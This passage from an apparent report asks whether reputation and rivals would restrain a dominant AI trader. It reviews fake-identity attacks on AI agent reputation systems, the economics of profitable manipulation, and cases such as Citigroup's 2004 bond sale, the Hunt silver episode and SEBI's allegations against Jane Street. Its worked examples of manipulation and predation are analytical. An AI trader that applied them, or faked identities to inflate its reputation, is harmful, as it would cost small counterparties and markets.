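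These reputations were unreliable even though the records were permanent. Posting feedback cost a median of less than six cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Depending on the blockchain, Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as coordinated fake identities. Without these reviewers, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum and 87% on Base would have no valid feedback. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, yet a single extreme rating could have pulled its average to zero. Owners can also transfer the tokens, so a buyer can acquire a good record along with the name. *AgentValve* (2026) notes that more than 98% of the feedback includes neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

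Better scoring can solve only part of the problem. As *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recounts, Cheng and Friedman proved that a participant can use fake identities to manipulate any scoring rule that treats all identities alike. Some rules that treat identities differently can resist this manipulation, for example by giving more weight to people the user already trusts. *AgentValve* proposes limiting how much honest agents will risk on any group of other agents, with a limit that the group cannot raise by inventing members. An honest newcomer would presumably start with a low limit too, so this approach would also put newcomers at a disadvantage.

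Other proposals tie agents to people. Under *SAGA* (2025), only users can register agents, so an agent that copies itself passes its identity on to the copy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests linking each agent to a human principal, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same one. A trader could then no longer use its other agents to pose as satisfied customers. But a large firm might register agents under different employees or subsidiaries, unless the registry traced them all to a common owner.

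A registered name also does not guarantee that the same program is behind it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists threats to such schemes, including an agent that runs on an altered model and an owner who denies responsibility for an agent's actions. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) reports that existing work has not fully solved how to verifiably link user, code and responsibility. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), no current standard guarantees that two agents are distinct, but model fingerprints, statements by operators or deposits might help to establish this.

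These proposals mainly concern open networks where strangers' agents meet. A regulated exchange could identify a dominant AI trader's legal owner from the first day, but the trader's counterparties could not look up how it had treated them unless the exchange or a regulator published that record.

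## How a large trader can profit from disturbing a market

Even a trader that nobody can identify bears part of any damage it does to its market, and a dominant trader may bear much of it. Supporters of the first view infer that a dominant trader would mostly hurt itself by disturbing a market. Whether they are right depends on how much a trader can earn from a disturbance, and some scholars have argued that it can earn nothing.

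### The claim that manipulation defeats itself

Fischel and Ross made the best-known version of this argument in 1991. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018), in *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, describe its two parts. First, buying a widely traded share should barely move its price, because holders will readily sell it and buy a similar share instead. Second, buying may raise the price if others suspect that the buyer knows something, but they will suspect the same when the trader sells, so the price will fall back to where it started. The trader will have bought at the dealers' asking price and sold at their lower bid price, losing the difference. Would-be manipulators would therefore lose money until they gave up, and no law against them would be needed.

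Fox and colleagues answer the first part by pointing out that dealers on an anonymous market adjust their prices after almost every order, because any order might come from someone with private information. The second part assumes that sales push the price down as far as purchases pushed it up. In a hypothetical example, a trader buys 10,000 shares at an average of $10.55 as the asking price climbs from $10.10 to $11.00. If its sales then move the price only half as far, it sells at an average of $10.75 and makes $2,000 at the dealers' expense.

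Such a lopsided response can be partly predictable. Before a company announces its earnings, dealers worry about insiders and react strongly to every order, and afterwards they react less. But a manipulator who buys before the announcement may be buying from an insider who knows the news is bad, and could be left with a large holding when it comes out. The response can also be lopsided when few orders are waiting on one side of the market.

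### A round trip that pays

A round trip is a series of purchases and sales that leaves the trader holding what it started with. Huberman and Stanzl (2004) found in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* that, if the market responds in the same way each time, some round trip will be profitable on average unless an order's permanent effect on the price is proportional to its size. Suppose one order for 100 shares permanently moves the price less than 100 one-share orders do. A trader can then buy in small lots and sell in one large lot, which lowers the price by less than the purchases raised it.

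In the example below, the price starts at 100, and an order for *v* units permanently moves it by θ × f(*v*). The trader also pays a temporary cost, because the order trades at a price κ*v* worse than the current one. With θ = 1 and κ = θ/2, the trader buys 0.25 units four times and then sells 1 unit.

| Trade | Proportional impact: trade price | Price afterwards | Square-root impact: trade price | Price afterwards |
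|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 0.25 | 100.125 | 100.25 | 100.125 | 100.5 |
| Buy 0.25 | 100.375 | 100.5 | 100.625 | 101 |
| Buy 0.25 | 100.625 | 100.75 | 101.125 | 101.5 |
| Buy 0.25 | 100.875 | 101 | 101.625 | 102 |
| Sell 1 | 100.5 | 100 | 101.5 | 101 |

If impact is proportional to trade size, the trader pays 100.5 in total and receives the same amount. If impact follows the square root of size, the trader pays 100.875 and receives 101.5, a profit of 0.625θ. The trader profits because four small purchases raise the price by 2, while a single sale four times as large as each purchase lowers it by only 1.

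The profit depends on some strong assumptions. Each order trades before its own permanent impact arrives. If the trader had to pay that impact too, the same round trip would lose 0.875θ. The example also leaves out fees, and the 0.625θ is an average, so the actual result could differ widely by chance. The profit also depends on κ. When permanent impact is proportional, Huberman and Stanzl show that no round trip is profitable if each order trades at a price worse by at least half its permanent impact, and κ = θ/2 is exactly at that limit.

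In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained a program to discover profitable round trips. They report that many studies have found that the price moves less than proportionally with the size of an order. But those studies may be measuring the immediate reaction to an order, part of which soon fades. Huberman and Stanzl's result restricts only the part that lasts, so a less than proportional immediate reaction does not prove that manipulation is profitable.

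Noise can hide a round trip's expected profit. Tsaknaki and colleagues tested a simple round trip in a simulated market with volatility based on Microsoft's shares. The results varied from run to run by about 45 times the average gain, so even after 1,000 runs the researchers could not tell the gain from luck. A dominant trader has an advantage because it can repeat the trade many more times and wait out the losses.

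A trader can also profit from changes in liquidity (how easily people can trade without moving the price). In one of Huberman and Stanzl's examples, each unit traded moves the price by 1 in the first two periods and has no effect in the third. A trader who starts at a price of 10 can buy one unit at 11 and another at 12, then sell both at 12, for a profit of 1. Doubling the orders quadruples the profit, so large traders gain most when a market is about to become easier to trade in.

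Dealers would probably not tolerate such losses for long. They can protect themselves by offering everyone worse prices, which Fox and colleagues consider the main lasting harm from this kind of manipulation. In the square-root example, doubling κ would eliminate the profit, but a round trip slightly more than half the size would still earn about 0.13θ. A dominant trader would also pay the higher cost on all its honest trades.

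Dealers might also learn to recognise the pattern. In Huberman and Stanzl's model, they see the total volume but not who placed the orders. That assumption is reasonable for a small trader on an anonymous exchange, but less so for one behind 40% of all trades, because dealers who had seen it buy and then sell many times would stop raising their prices when it bought.

### Gains from outside the market

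A trader can lose money on a round trip and still profit overall if the value of something else it owns depends on the price. Fox and colleagues take their example from *United States v. Mulheren*. Ivan Boesky and Carl Icahn held 6.7 million shares of Gulf & Western, and the chairman had said the company would buy them only at the market price. The next morning John Mulheren's firm bought 75,000 shares, and the price rose from $44.75 to $45. Within ten minutes Boesky and Icahn had called to accept the offer. The extra 25 cents brought them about $1.68 million, while Mulheren lost $64,406 on his purchase. A jury found that he had bought the shares to raise the price for Boesky, but an appeals court overturned his conviction in 1991 because the evidence was too weak.

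Whatever Mulheren intended, the trades that moved the price involved only one share for every 90 whose value depended on it. When the amounts differ this much, a trader can profit without lopsided price impact. A dominant trader is likely to hold many contracts whose value depends on market prices, so it has more opportunities of this kind than a small trader.

Share prices can also affect a company's value. *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) shows that this can give a trader with no private information a reason to sell. If managers take a falling share price as bad news and cancel a good project, the company loses value, and the trader can buy the shares back at a lower price.

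### Trading against someone who has to sell

A predatory trader profits from the price impact of someone else's orders. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models a market with a few large traders and many long-term investors, who will hold more of an asset only if its price falls. When one large trader gets into financial trouble, the others learn that it has to sell.

In the paper's main example, two large traders each hold 8 shares and can hold at most 10, and the price is 116. Each share they sell lowers the price by 1, and each share they buy raises it by 1. One trader suddenly has to sell everything. The other, the predator, sells its own 8 shares at the same time, and the price falls to 100. Once the distressed trader has finished selling, the predator buys 10 shares and the price recovers to 110. The table compares this with the outcome if the predator had waited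 and then bought 2 shares.

| | Second trader waits | Second trader preys |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | 108 | 100 |
| Distressed trader receives for its 8 shares | 896 | 864 |
| Second trader's net spending to end with 10 shares | 218 | 186 |

The predator gains 32, and the distressed trader loses the same amount. The predator keeps selling even after the price drops below 110, although it knows the price will end up at 110. It sells its last share at an average of 101 and later buys it back at an average of 100.50, because the distressed trader is still pushing the price down.

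Competition between predators protects the victim because each wants to buy back before the others do, so they stop selling sooner. The figures below come from Brunnermeier and Pedersen's formula, with a third of the large traders in distress and the group's total holdings and capacity fixed.

| Number of predators | Lowest price | Final price | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110.0 | 113.3 | 3.3 |
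| 6 | 112.5 | 113.3 | 0.8 |
| 18 | 113.1 | 113.3 | 0.3 |

If several healthy large traders have enough unused capacity, they start buying a distressed fund's assets at once and none of them preys on it. The fund is therefore in most danger when it faces a single dominant trader, which has no rival that might buy the cheap assets first. A dominant trader whose reputation for toughness has kept rivals away would have made predation more profitable for itself.

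A large trader can also cause the distress it profits from. Lenders often make a fund sell when its wealth falls below some level. If a fund is close to that level, the trader can push it below by selling the same assets, which lowers their price, and then profit from the forced sale.

### A truce between large traders

In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, the predator gains as much as the victim loses. Two traders who were equally likely to be the victim would therefore gain nothing on average from agreeing to leave each other alone. In *Episodic Liquidity Crises* (Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan, 2007), they have a reason to agree, because trading quickly costs extra. The price in this model depends on both how many shares the large traders hold (permanent impact) and how fast they are trading (temporary impact). A trader that has to sell by the end of the day does best to sell at a steady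 rate. If a predator is present, both race to sell, and the predator buys back later.

Suppose a forced sale of *x* shares permanently lowers the price by γ*x*. If temporary impact is negligible, predation costs the victim γ*x*²/3 and earns the predator half as much, γ*x*²/6. For a sale of 1 million shares that lowers the price by $3, the victim loses $1 million and the predator gains $500,000. When temporary impact dominates, the predator's gain approaches four-fifths of the victim's loss. The rest of the loss goes to the investors who buy at the depressed prices.

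These models show how much a trader can earn by disturbing a market, but none of them counts the harm to the trader's own stake in that market. Their long-term investors respond only to the current price and never leave because someone has disturbed the market. A dominant trader that expected 40% of the market's future surplus would give up the $500,000 only if preying on the fund would reduce that surplus by more than $1.25 million. One forced sale might not frighten investors enough to cause a loss that large, especially if they think the price fell because the fund was in trouble.

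Carlin and colleagues therefore examine whether the relationship between large traders can restrain them. In their model, two large traders meet repeatedly, and each has some chance of having to sell in any period. They can keep a truce in which neither preys on the other. If one breaks it, they prey on each other from then on.

The comparison is the same as for any other kind of cheating. With the predator's one-time gain G set to 1, and the predator gaining half of what the victim loses, the cost L of ending the truce is, per period,

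L = 2p − q + pq,

where p is the trader's own chance of distress and q is the other's. The trader loses 2 each time it needs help and doesn't get it, and it gains 1 each time it can prey on the other. The small last term adjusts for periods when both are in trouble. The truce holds if G ≤ L × δ/(1 − δ) for each trader.

### Who breaks the truce

Suppose one trader has a 5% chance of distress in each period and the other has a 20% chance. The first trader's L is 0.10 − 0.20 + 0.01 = −0.09. It would be better off without the truce even if preying brought no immediate gain, so no amount of patience will make it cooperate. The second trader's L is 0.36, so it strongly prefers that the truce continue.

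The table applies the formula from Carlin and colleagues to several pairs of traders, in markets at the two extremes.

| Chances of distress | Lowest δ if the predator gains half of the victim's loss | Lowest δ if it gains four-fifths |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 0.806 | 0.943 |
| 15% and 20% | 0.885 | No truce |
| 10% and 20% | 0.980 | No truce |
| 5% and 20% | No truce | No truce |

When distress is rare, the smaller chance must be at least half the larger one in the first kind of market and at least four-fifths of it in the second. These minimums apply even if the traders are infinitely patient. If they are less patient, their chances must be closer to equal.

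Carlin and colleagues also apply the model to market shares, assuming that the more client orders a firm handles, the more often it has to trade a large block quickly. In their example, the truce can hold only if each firm has between 36% and 64% of the business. They suggest that a firm with more than 64% might let its rival grow, because a rival that needed help more often would have a reason to cooperate.

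The model predicts that the firm that seldom needs help will break the truce, whether or not it is the bigger one. A dominant trader that uses its own money, has deep reserves and can always wait seldom needs help, so it would prey on the others. A dominant trader that carries most clients' orders may be more vulnerable, because it often has to sell in a hurry and a smaller rival with few clients can exploit that. Whether a dominant AI trader would break the truce therefore depends more on its capital, its borrowing and its obligations to clients than on its share of the volume.

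Unequal traders might still cooperate if one paid the other. In the 5% and 20% case, the second trader could pay the first 0.2 per period and still be better off than without the truce. The first trader's L would rise to 0.11, enough for it to cooperate if its δ were at least about 0.90. The payment could be regular fees or a share of profitable business, though an explicit agreement between rival dealers might break antitrust law.

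### Why cooperation fails when the stakes are high

In real emergencies, forced sales vary in size, and the profit from preying on the seller rises with the square of the amount sold. A sale three times as large yields nine times the profit, while the value of future cooperation stays the same. Above some size, the immediate profit exceeds the value of future cooperation, however good the relationship has been.

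Carlin and colleagues show that the traders can plan for this. They leave each other alone in emergencies below a certain size, prey in larger ones, and then go back to cooperating without punishing anyone. For the pair with equal 20% chances of distress, in a market where the predator gains half of the victim's loss, the formula gives these results if the sizes follow a bell curve:

| δ | Largest emergency in which they cooperate (standard deviations) | Share of emergencies in which they prey |
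|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | No truce | All |
| 0.96 | 2.1 | 3.2% |
| 0.97 | 2.7 | 0.7% |
| 0.98 | 3.4 | 0.06% |

If all emergencies were the same size, a δ of 0.806 would be enough for this pair. With varying sizes, they need about 0.951, because the truce does not cover the largest emergencies, where help would be worth most.

The worst emergencies also weaken cooperation, because a trader close to bankruptcy may not be around to return a favour or punish anyone. Both sides can then see a last round coming, and they stop cooperating, as players do in a repeated game with a known end.

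Traders who meet in several markets can cooperate more easily, because breaking the truce in one market can end it in all of them. The pair above would need a δ of only about 0.93 with two markets and 0.89 with ten. But when an emergency is large enough to break the truce, they prey on each other in every market at once. A dominant trader that is active everywhere might make crises rarer but more widespread.

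There is some evidence that relationships between traders matter in this way. Carlin and colleagues cite a study of shares that moved to a different spot on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, where a specialist managed trading in each share. Trading costs rose around the move, but brokers who moved too, and so kept working with the same specialist, paid less. Another study found that banks lend to one another when they are short of cash. Carlin and colleagues also mention a 2004 bond sale by Citigroup that angered rival dealers, who said it broke an unspoken agreement. One study found severe market-wide shortages of liquidity in only 14 months between 1962 and 1999, though these shortages could have other causes, such as bad news that reaches every trader at once. Carlin and colleagues knew of no study that had sorted securities by permanent and temporary impact, which a proper test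 of their predictions would require.

### What a small counterparty can offer

A truce of this kind between large traders does not protect small counterparties. A small fund can't move the price enough to prey on a dominant trader, so it has nothing to offer in return for being left alone. It might even lose from the truce, because investors who buy during a rushed sale pay less than they would in an orderly one.

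The fund can offer to pay the dominant trader to handle its sale in an orderly way. In the earlier example, preying on a forced sale of 1 million shares earns the trader $500,000 and costs the fund $1 million. The fund would pay up to $1 million to avoid this, and any fee above $500,000 would earn the trader more than preying. Carlin and colleagues describe large traders collecting such payments through the gap between their buying and selling prices. The fund has to trust the trader not to use what it learns about the order, which gives the trader a reason to protect its reputation. US law also forbids an agent to trade ahead of a client's order.

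This is real restraint, since the market stays calm and the trader keeps its word. But a fund with no one else to trade with may pay almost as much in fees as it would have lost to predatory trading.

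## Past episodes of large traders disturbing their own markets

Models of predatory trading end when the trader has taken its profit, but in real markets rivals, customers and authorities can respond afterwards. Citigroup's sale of about €11 billion of European government bonds in 18 seconds on August 2, 2004 is a good test of whether the prospect of such responses restrains a large trader. The bank was a leading arranger of new debt for the governments whose bonds it sold, and it expected to deal with them and with rival banks for years.

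### Eighteen seconds in August

Citigroup sold the bonds on MTS, an electronic market where banks trade government bonds with one another. MTS required dealers to post firm buying and selling prices for several hours a day, so other banks always had large bids they could accept. Dealers based these bids on the price of German bond futures, which trade on the Eurex exchange.

According to the British Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2005), a Citigroup trader proposed exploiting this in an email on July 20. He suggested waiting until the volume of bonds that dealers were bidding for within 2 cents of the market price exceeded the volume of futures needed to move the futures price by 10 cents. Citigroup would then push up the futures price, bond bids would follow, and it would sell bonds to all the bidders at once. This relied on a version of the lopsided price impact that makes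 round trips profitable. Four other traders developed the plan and nicknamed it "Dr Evil".

That morning the traders bought 66,214 futures contracts, about 18% of those traded while they were buying. At 10:28 they used specially configured software to accept bids for 119 different bonds. They wanted to sell €8 billion to €9 billion and had assumed that 20% to 30% of the orders would fail, but this did not happen. Confirmations were slow to arrive, so they ran the software again on some of the bonds. They sold €3.8 billion more than they owned, and bought that amount back an hour later at lower prices. The day's profit was $18.2 million.

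The amount that dealers were quoting for the 119 bonds fell from €12.4 billion at 10:25 to €195 million at 10:35. In a sample of seven bonds, prices dropped by 0.15% to 0.37%, and most recovered about half of that within an hour. Quotes for the most heavily traded bonds were back to normal by early afternoon, but some dealers stayed away for up to three days.

### The unspoken rule

Rival dealers complained that Citigroup had broken "an unspoken agreement not to flood the market", according to a newspaper report quoted by Carlin and colleagues. But one banker told GlobalCapital that the trade was "only unfair because I didn't think of it". That September, the magazine's *Under pressure, Citigroup climbs down on govie raid* pointed out that nobody could have stated the dealers' rule beforehand.

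Others felt betrayed. GlobalCapital's *FSA sends confusing signal with £14m Citigroup fine* quotes the head of a rival trading desk, who said banks had called Citigroup that day to ask whether it had made a mistake, and would have helped if it had. The banks then watched Citigroup use the same method to buy bonds back. Unlike the victims of JPMorgan's spoofing, they therefore knew who was responsible.

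The July 20 email leaked in February 2005, which made them angrier. Its author had listed possible side effects that he thought would help the bank, including driving out some smaller dealers. He hoped the market would become more like the American one, which was more profitable for big banks. The regulator found that some of the traders never saw the email and that not all agreed with it. But the email is still some evidence against the argument that a large trader protects its market because it bears much of any damage, since the trader who wrote it expected his bank to gain from the damage.

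Dealers had little power to retaliate on MTS, where the rules obliged them to keep quoting prices. The Irish Times' *Traders make lucrative attack on their rivals* reported that dealers hoped governments would exclude Citigroup from selling new bonds. The Belgian, Dutch and Portuguese governments were reportedly annoyed, and Italy's was furious because MTS had started there. Citigroup's senior debt bankers spent much of August travelling between capitals to reassure them. In September the head of its capital markets business told staff that the bank regretted the trade.

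### What the trade cost Citigroup

In 2003 Citigroup arranged 10.1% of these governments' debt sales, more than any other bank. In the nearly two years after the trade, it arranged only 2.3% of €155 billion, according to Bloomberg figures in the NZ Herald. Italy and Austria, which had been two of its best customers, shunned it. It also fell from third to 14th among advisers on European privatisations.

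Deutsche Bank, one of the banks that displaced Citigroup, collected about $29 million for underwriting the bonds, roughly three times as much as Citigroup did. If Citigroup had earned as much, it would have collected another $19 million or so, slightly more than it made from the trade. This estimate leaves out the lost privatisation work.

The trade may not explain the whole decline. In September 2004 Japan shut Citigroup's private bank there over failures to police money laundering, and Citigroup was also paying billions of dollars to settle lawsuits over Enron and WorldCom. The boycott was also incomplete. Euromoney's *Strong medicine from Dr Evil* notes that Greece hired Citigroup for a €5 billion bond sale in March 2005. By 2006 the head of Citigroup's government debt team said that the trade had hurt business in the following months but was no longer a factor.

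The official penalties were modest. The Financial Services Authority took Citigroup's profit and added a £4 million penalty, for a total of about £14 million, which left the bank with a loss of about $7.3 million on the trade. Citigroup could not hope to escape detection, because everyone knew within hours who had made the trade. The regulator found carelessness and poor controls, but did not find that the bank had manipulated the market. GlobalCapital asked whether the same trade would have been acceptable if managers had reviewed it properly. In *FSA Fine on Citigroup is total nonsense*, Varma objected that the regulator had penalised the bank without having to prove any serious charge.

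In October 2005, the MTS appeals board found that Citigroup had broken the market's rules on professionalism and smooth operation, and suspended the bank for a month, according to Mondo Visione's *MTS Wise Men Committee (Appeals Board, Collegio Di Probiviri)* (2005). German prosecutors found no criminal offence. Italian prosecutors took seven Citigroup employees to trial for market manipulation, but a court in Rome acquitted them all, as Blitz Quotidiano reported.

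Citigroup's customers punished it more severely than its regulators did, which supports the view that future dealings can restrain a large trader. But the risk of losing those customers did not stop the trade. The bank's compliance, legal and risk departments never considered the plan, so they could not warn that it would harm the bank's relationships. In July the bank had encouraged the trading desk to take more risk and increase profits, while much of the business at stake belonged to the bankers who arranged debt sales. Citigroup promised not to repeat the trade. MTS limited how much banks could trade in any two minutes, but lifted the limit after five weeks.

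### Corners in New York

Corners provide a longer record of large traders who repeatedly traded against the same opponents. A corner usually traps short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less.

Allen, Litov and Mei (2004), in *Large Investors, Price Manipulation, and Limits to Arbitrage*, studied 13 stock and gold corners from 1863 to 1928, along with the silver episode of 1980. They started from a published chronology of Wall Street, dropped cases they could not confirm elsewhere, and collected daily prices and volumes by hand from old newspapers. The table shows their averages.

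| | Earlier weeks | Ten days before the corner and the day itself | Ten days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily return | 0.4% | 3.3% | −2.9% |
| Standard deviation of daily returns | 2.9% | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| Gap between the day's high and low | 2.9% | 7.5% | 4.0% |

A few extreme cases account for much of the increase. In both corners of the Harlem Railway, daily returns varied less in the days before the corner than they had earlier. The worst case was Northern Pacific in 1901, when two groups fighting for control of the railroad cornered its shares by accident. The price rose from $170 to $1,000 in a day. Short sellers had to sell other shares to raise money, and an index of railroad shares fell 7.7%. Trading in Northern Pacific then fell from an average of about 119,000 shares a day to fewer than 1,000. Effects on the wider market were mixed, and prices generally recovered by the fourth day.

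Allen and colleagues class ten of the 14 corners as successful, meaning that the trader controlled nearly all the supply and could dictate prices. They did not measure profits, but infer that corners were profitable because people kept attempting them until the practice was outlawed. The published version, Allen, Litov and Mei (2006), adds a model in which corners can result from rational behaviour.

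Some corners were clearly profitable. Cornelius Vanderbilt bought Harlem shares at $8 or $9 in early 1863 and made short sellers settle at $179. But cornering a stock did not guarantee a profit. Allan Ryan cornered the carmaker Stutz in 1920 and settled with the short sellers at $550 a share, but was bankrupt two years later. In 1923 Clarence Saunders cornered shares in his own grocery chain, Piggly Wiggly, but the New York Stock Exchange removed them from trading and he later lost the company.

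Vanderbilt, Jay Gould and Daniel Drew were behind seven of the nine corners before 1900. They knew each other's methods well. Vanderbilt caught Drew in corners in 1863 and 1864. When Vanderbilt tried a third time in 1868, Drew defeated him by issuing new shares in the Erie Railroad, where Drew was a director. Later that year Drew and Gould were betting on a fall in Erie shares when Gould secretly changed sides and cornered him. In September 1872 Drew tried to corner Gould. Two months later he joined Gould in selling another railroad's shares short, and Gould cornered him again.

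Reputation restrained traders only weakly here, even though everyone knew who had cheated whom. Drew seems to have kept returning because he hoped to win the next round. Allen and colleagues suggest that other short sellers may have accepted the risk because they made enough money when nobody cornered the market.

The stock exchange eventually did more than the victims could. It suspended trading in Stutz and changed its rules so that it could postpone deliveries, which gives short sellers time to find shares. After 1920 the study includes only one deliberate stock corner, in Piggly Wiggly shares. But the new rule probably doesn't explain much of the decline, because the study includes nine corners between 1863 and 1872 and only one in the next 47 years. Corners also didn't disappear. Salomon Brothers was caught attempting one in US Treasury notes in 1991.

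### The Hunts and silver

In the summer of 1979, members of the Hunt family, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, greatly increased their purchases of silver. According to the SEC staff report *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), the family and related companies had more than 195 million ounces by the end of 1979, about 15% of estimated world stocks. About half was in futures. At the end of December, a deposit of at most $30,000 was enough to hold a contract worth more than $170,000. Silver rose from less than $10 an ounce in July to more than $50 on January 17, 1980.

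The Hunts' futures position gave them power over anyone who had promised to deliver silver. Berkovitz reports in *Speculative Position Limits and Metals* (2010) that the Hunts and one other group owned more than half of the deliverable silver in the warehouses of COMEX, the New York metals exchange. Their futures contracts for March delivery covered another 122% of the silver there.

On January 7, COMEX limited each trader to 2,000 silver contracts, or 10 million ounces, while the Hunts held nearly 100 million ounces in futures on the two main US exchanges. Two weeks later it allowed traders only to close existing positions. In The New American (1986), Herbert Hunt blamed the exchanges for the collapse that followed, saying they had left him "a seller without buyers".

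By March 27 the price of silver had fallen to $10.80 an ounce, making 195 million ounces worth about $4.6 billion less than at the end of December. The family could not meet its brokers' demands for cash, and for six days officials feared that its default would disrupt the US financial system. The brokers had never insisted on knowing how much silver the Hunts held at other firms. The two brothers at the centre of the scheme lost more than $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in ’79 and ’80*.

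The Hunts had far more to lose in silver than anyone else, but their fortune depended on a high price, not on a market that worked well for others. *A Tale of Two Silver Markets* describes how the CFTC fined the family $500,000 after the family gained control of an estimated third of the US soybean crop in 1977. Barely two years later they did much the same in silver. For the silver episode, Bunker Hunt accepted a $10 million penalty and a ban from all commodity trading, on top of the trading losses, as the Los Angeles Times' *$10-Million Fine Levied on Nelson Bunker Hunt* (1989) reported. After the crisis, the CFTC made exchanges set position limits for every commodity that did not already have a federal limit.

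### Hong Kong in August 1998

In Hong Kong, the government traded against the funds it accused of manipulation. The Hong Kong dollar is fixed at about 7.8 to the US dollar. When investors sell large amounts of it to the monetary authority, banks have fewer Hong Kong dollars to lend, so interest rates rise and share prices tend to fall. A fund could therefore profit even if the exchange rate held, by selling share-index futures and then selling the currency, a strategy traders called the double play.

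Joseph Yam, the head of the monetary authority, estimated that funds had borrowed HK$30 billion at a cost of about HK$4 million a day and sold 80,000 index futures. Each contract gained HK$50 for every point the index fell, so a fall of 1,000 points would earn them HK$4 billion. That would exceed their borrowing costs if the fall came within 1,000 days.

From August 14 to August 28, the government spent HK$118 billion (about US$15 billion) on shares. The Hang Seng index rose almost 18%, from 6,660 to 7,830. Each fund's result depended on when it had sold, and there is no full public account of their gains and losses. In September the authorities also made it harder to push up interest rates by selling the currency, and tightened the rules on short selling. The government later sold most of its shares at a profit.

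Yam argued that the double play was manipulation because the funds were selling the currency to push down shares they had already bet against. Sceptics replied that Hong Kong was in recession and the index had already fallen about 60% in a year when the government stepped in. An investor who expected the fixed exchange rate to fail had good reason to sell both the currency and shares, without wanting one sale to affect the other. An international group of regulators and central bankers reported in 2000 that four hedge funds had held almost half of the open positions in index futures at the end of August 1998, but its members disagreed about whether this amounted to manipulation.

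The cost of the currency sales does not show whether the sellers were manipulating the market. Selling Hong Kong dollars at a fixed rate cost little more than interest, so it was an attractive bet for traders who honestly expected the currency to fall as well as for manipulators. In the Gulf & Western case, by contrast, the purchases lost money and made sense mainly as a way to raise the price for someone else.

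Most of the funds could leave Hong Kong at any time, so they had little future business there to protect. The Hong Kong dollar had already been attacked in October 1997 and in January and June 1998. No attack on that scale followed the government's purchases, but Russia's default that August also caused heavy losses at hedge funds and made it harder for them to borrow.

### Who restrained whom

| Trader | Most effective response | Did the trader do it again? |
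|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | Governments gave debt sales to other banks | It promised not to |
| New York cornerers | Exchange suspended trading and changed its rules | Often, before the exchange acted |
| Hunt family | Exchange limited positions, and the CFTC later banned Bunker Hunt | Yes after soybeans, but not after silver |
| Hong Kong funds | Government bought shares | Not on the same scale |

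Citigroup's was the only case in which customers imposed the main punishment. About a dozen governments were involved, and several were each large enough to matter to the bank. They knew who had made the trade and could easily hire Deutsche Bank instead. Each could act alone, so they did not need to organize a boycott. The small dealers who lost money on MTS also knew whom to blame, but they had none of the governments' other advantages. An AI trader that harmed thousands of small investors would probably have less to fear from its victims than Citigroup did, unless it also depended on a few large clients who objected.

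Exchanges and governments could act against traders who did not need anyone's goodwill, but they usually acted after the damage had begun. Their responses also had drawbacks. COMEX's limits helped end the Hunts' buying, but may have made the crash worse. Hong Kong's government had to risk US$15 billion of public money.

Like court records, famous cases leave out most traders who held back or went unpunished, so they probably make large traders look both less restrained and more often punished than they are. Citigroup's traders nearly carried out their plan on July 30, 2004, the last trading day before the sale. They bought futures, decided the price was rising too fast, and sold them. If they had dropped the plan then, hardly anyone outside the bank would have known.

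## Jane Street in India: a large algorithmic trader and many small counterparties

Jane Street is a New York firm that trades its own money in 45 countries, largely by algorithm. In July 2025 India's securities regulator, SEBI, accused it of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares, on 18 days. On one of those days, January 17, 2024, Jane Street was among about 1.6 million people and firms that traded options on the index. Jane Street denies the accusation, and no court or tribunal has decided who is right. The case is the closest recent parallel to a dominant AI trader facing thousands of small counterparties, although SEBI's allegations concern the firm and not the programs it used.

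### What SEBI alleges

A call option gains value when the index rises, and a put option gains value when it falls. Each option's final payout depends on the index's closing level on the day it expires. On January 17, an expiry day, trading in Bank Nifty options was 353 times as large as trading in the bank shares, measured by exposure to the index. SEBI's theory is that Jane Street moved the prices of the bank shares to profit in the much larger options market.

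The table follows SEBI's account of that day in its interim order, as published in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). Amounts are in dollars, at 85 rupees to the dollar.

| | Bank shares and futures | Bank Nifty options |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 11:47 a.m. | Bought $514 million | Added $3.8 billion of exposure to a fall in the index |
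| 11:49 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. | Sold $632 million | Sold some options and held the rest until they expired |
| Result for the day | Lost $7.2 million | Gained $86.5 million |

In SEBI's view, the morning purchases propped up the index, which made calls expensive and puts cheap. Jane Street sold the calls and bought the puts. Its afternoon sales then pushed the index down, and its options positions made money.

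Jane Street lost about 1.4% of what it had spent on shares and futures, but its option position was more than seven times as large. A fall of roughly 0.2% in the index, or 90 points, was therefore enough for the options to make up the loss. The index closed more than 1,100 points below its level at 9:22 a.m. As in the Gulf & Western purchases, a small loss on one holding raised the value of a much bigger one.

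SEBI found this pattern on 14 other days. Over the 15 days, Jane Street lost about $23 million on shares and futures and made $460 million on Bank Nifty options, or nearly $20 for each dollar lost.

SEBI alleges that on three more days the firm concentrated its trading in the last hour. The index's closing level is an average of prices over the final 30 minutes, so heavy selling then can lower it. On July 10, 2024, Jane Street sold about $330 million of bank shares and futures after 2:30 p.m., and by the close it held options with $5.2 billion of exposure that would profit if the index fell.

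SEBI also cited three days in May 2025, when it says the firm did much the same with Nifty, a broader share index. It put the total unlawful gain at 48.4 billion rupees ($570 million). Informist's *SEBI bars Jane Street entities from securities market on index manipulation* (2025) reported that SEBI barred four Jane Street companies from the Indian securities market and moved to impound that sum.

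### The arbitrage defence

Jane Street says it was doing conventional index arbitrage, which means buying where the price is cheap and selling where it is expensive. *More than arb*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, reports that when the market opened on January 17, option prices implied an index more than 500 points above the value of the underlying shares.

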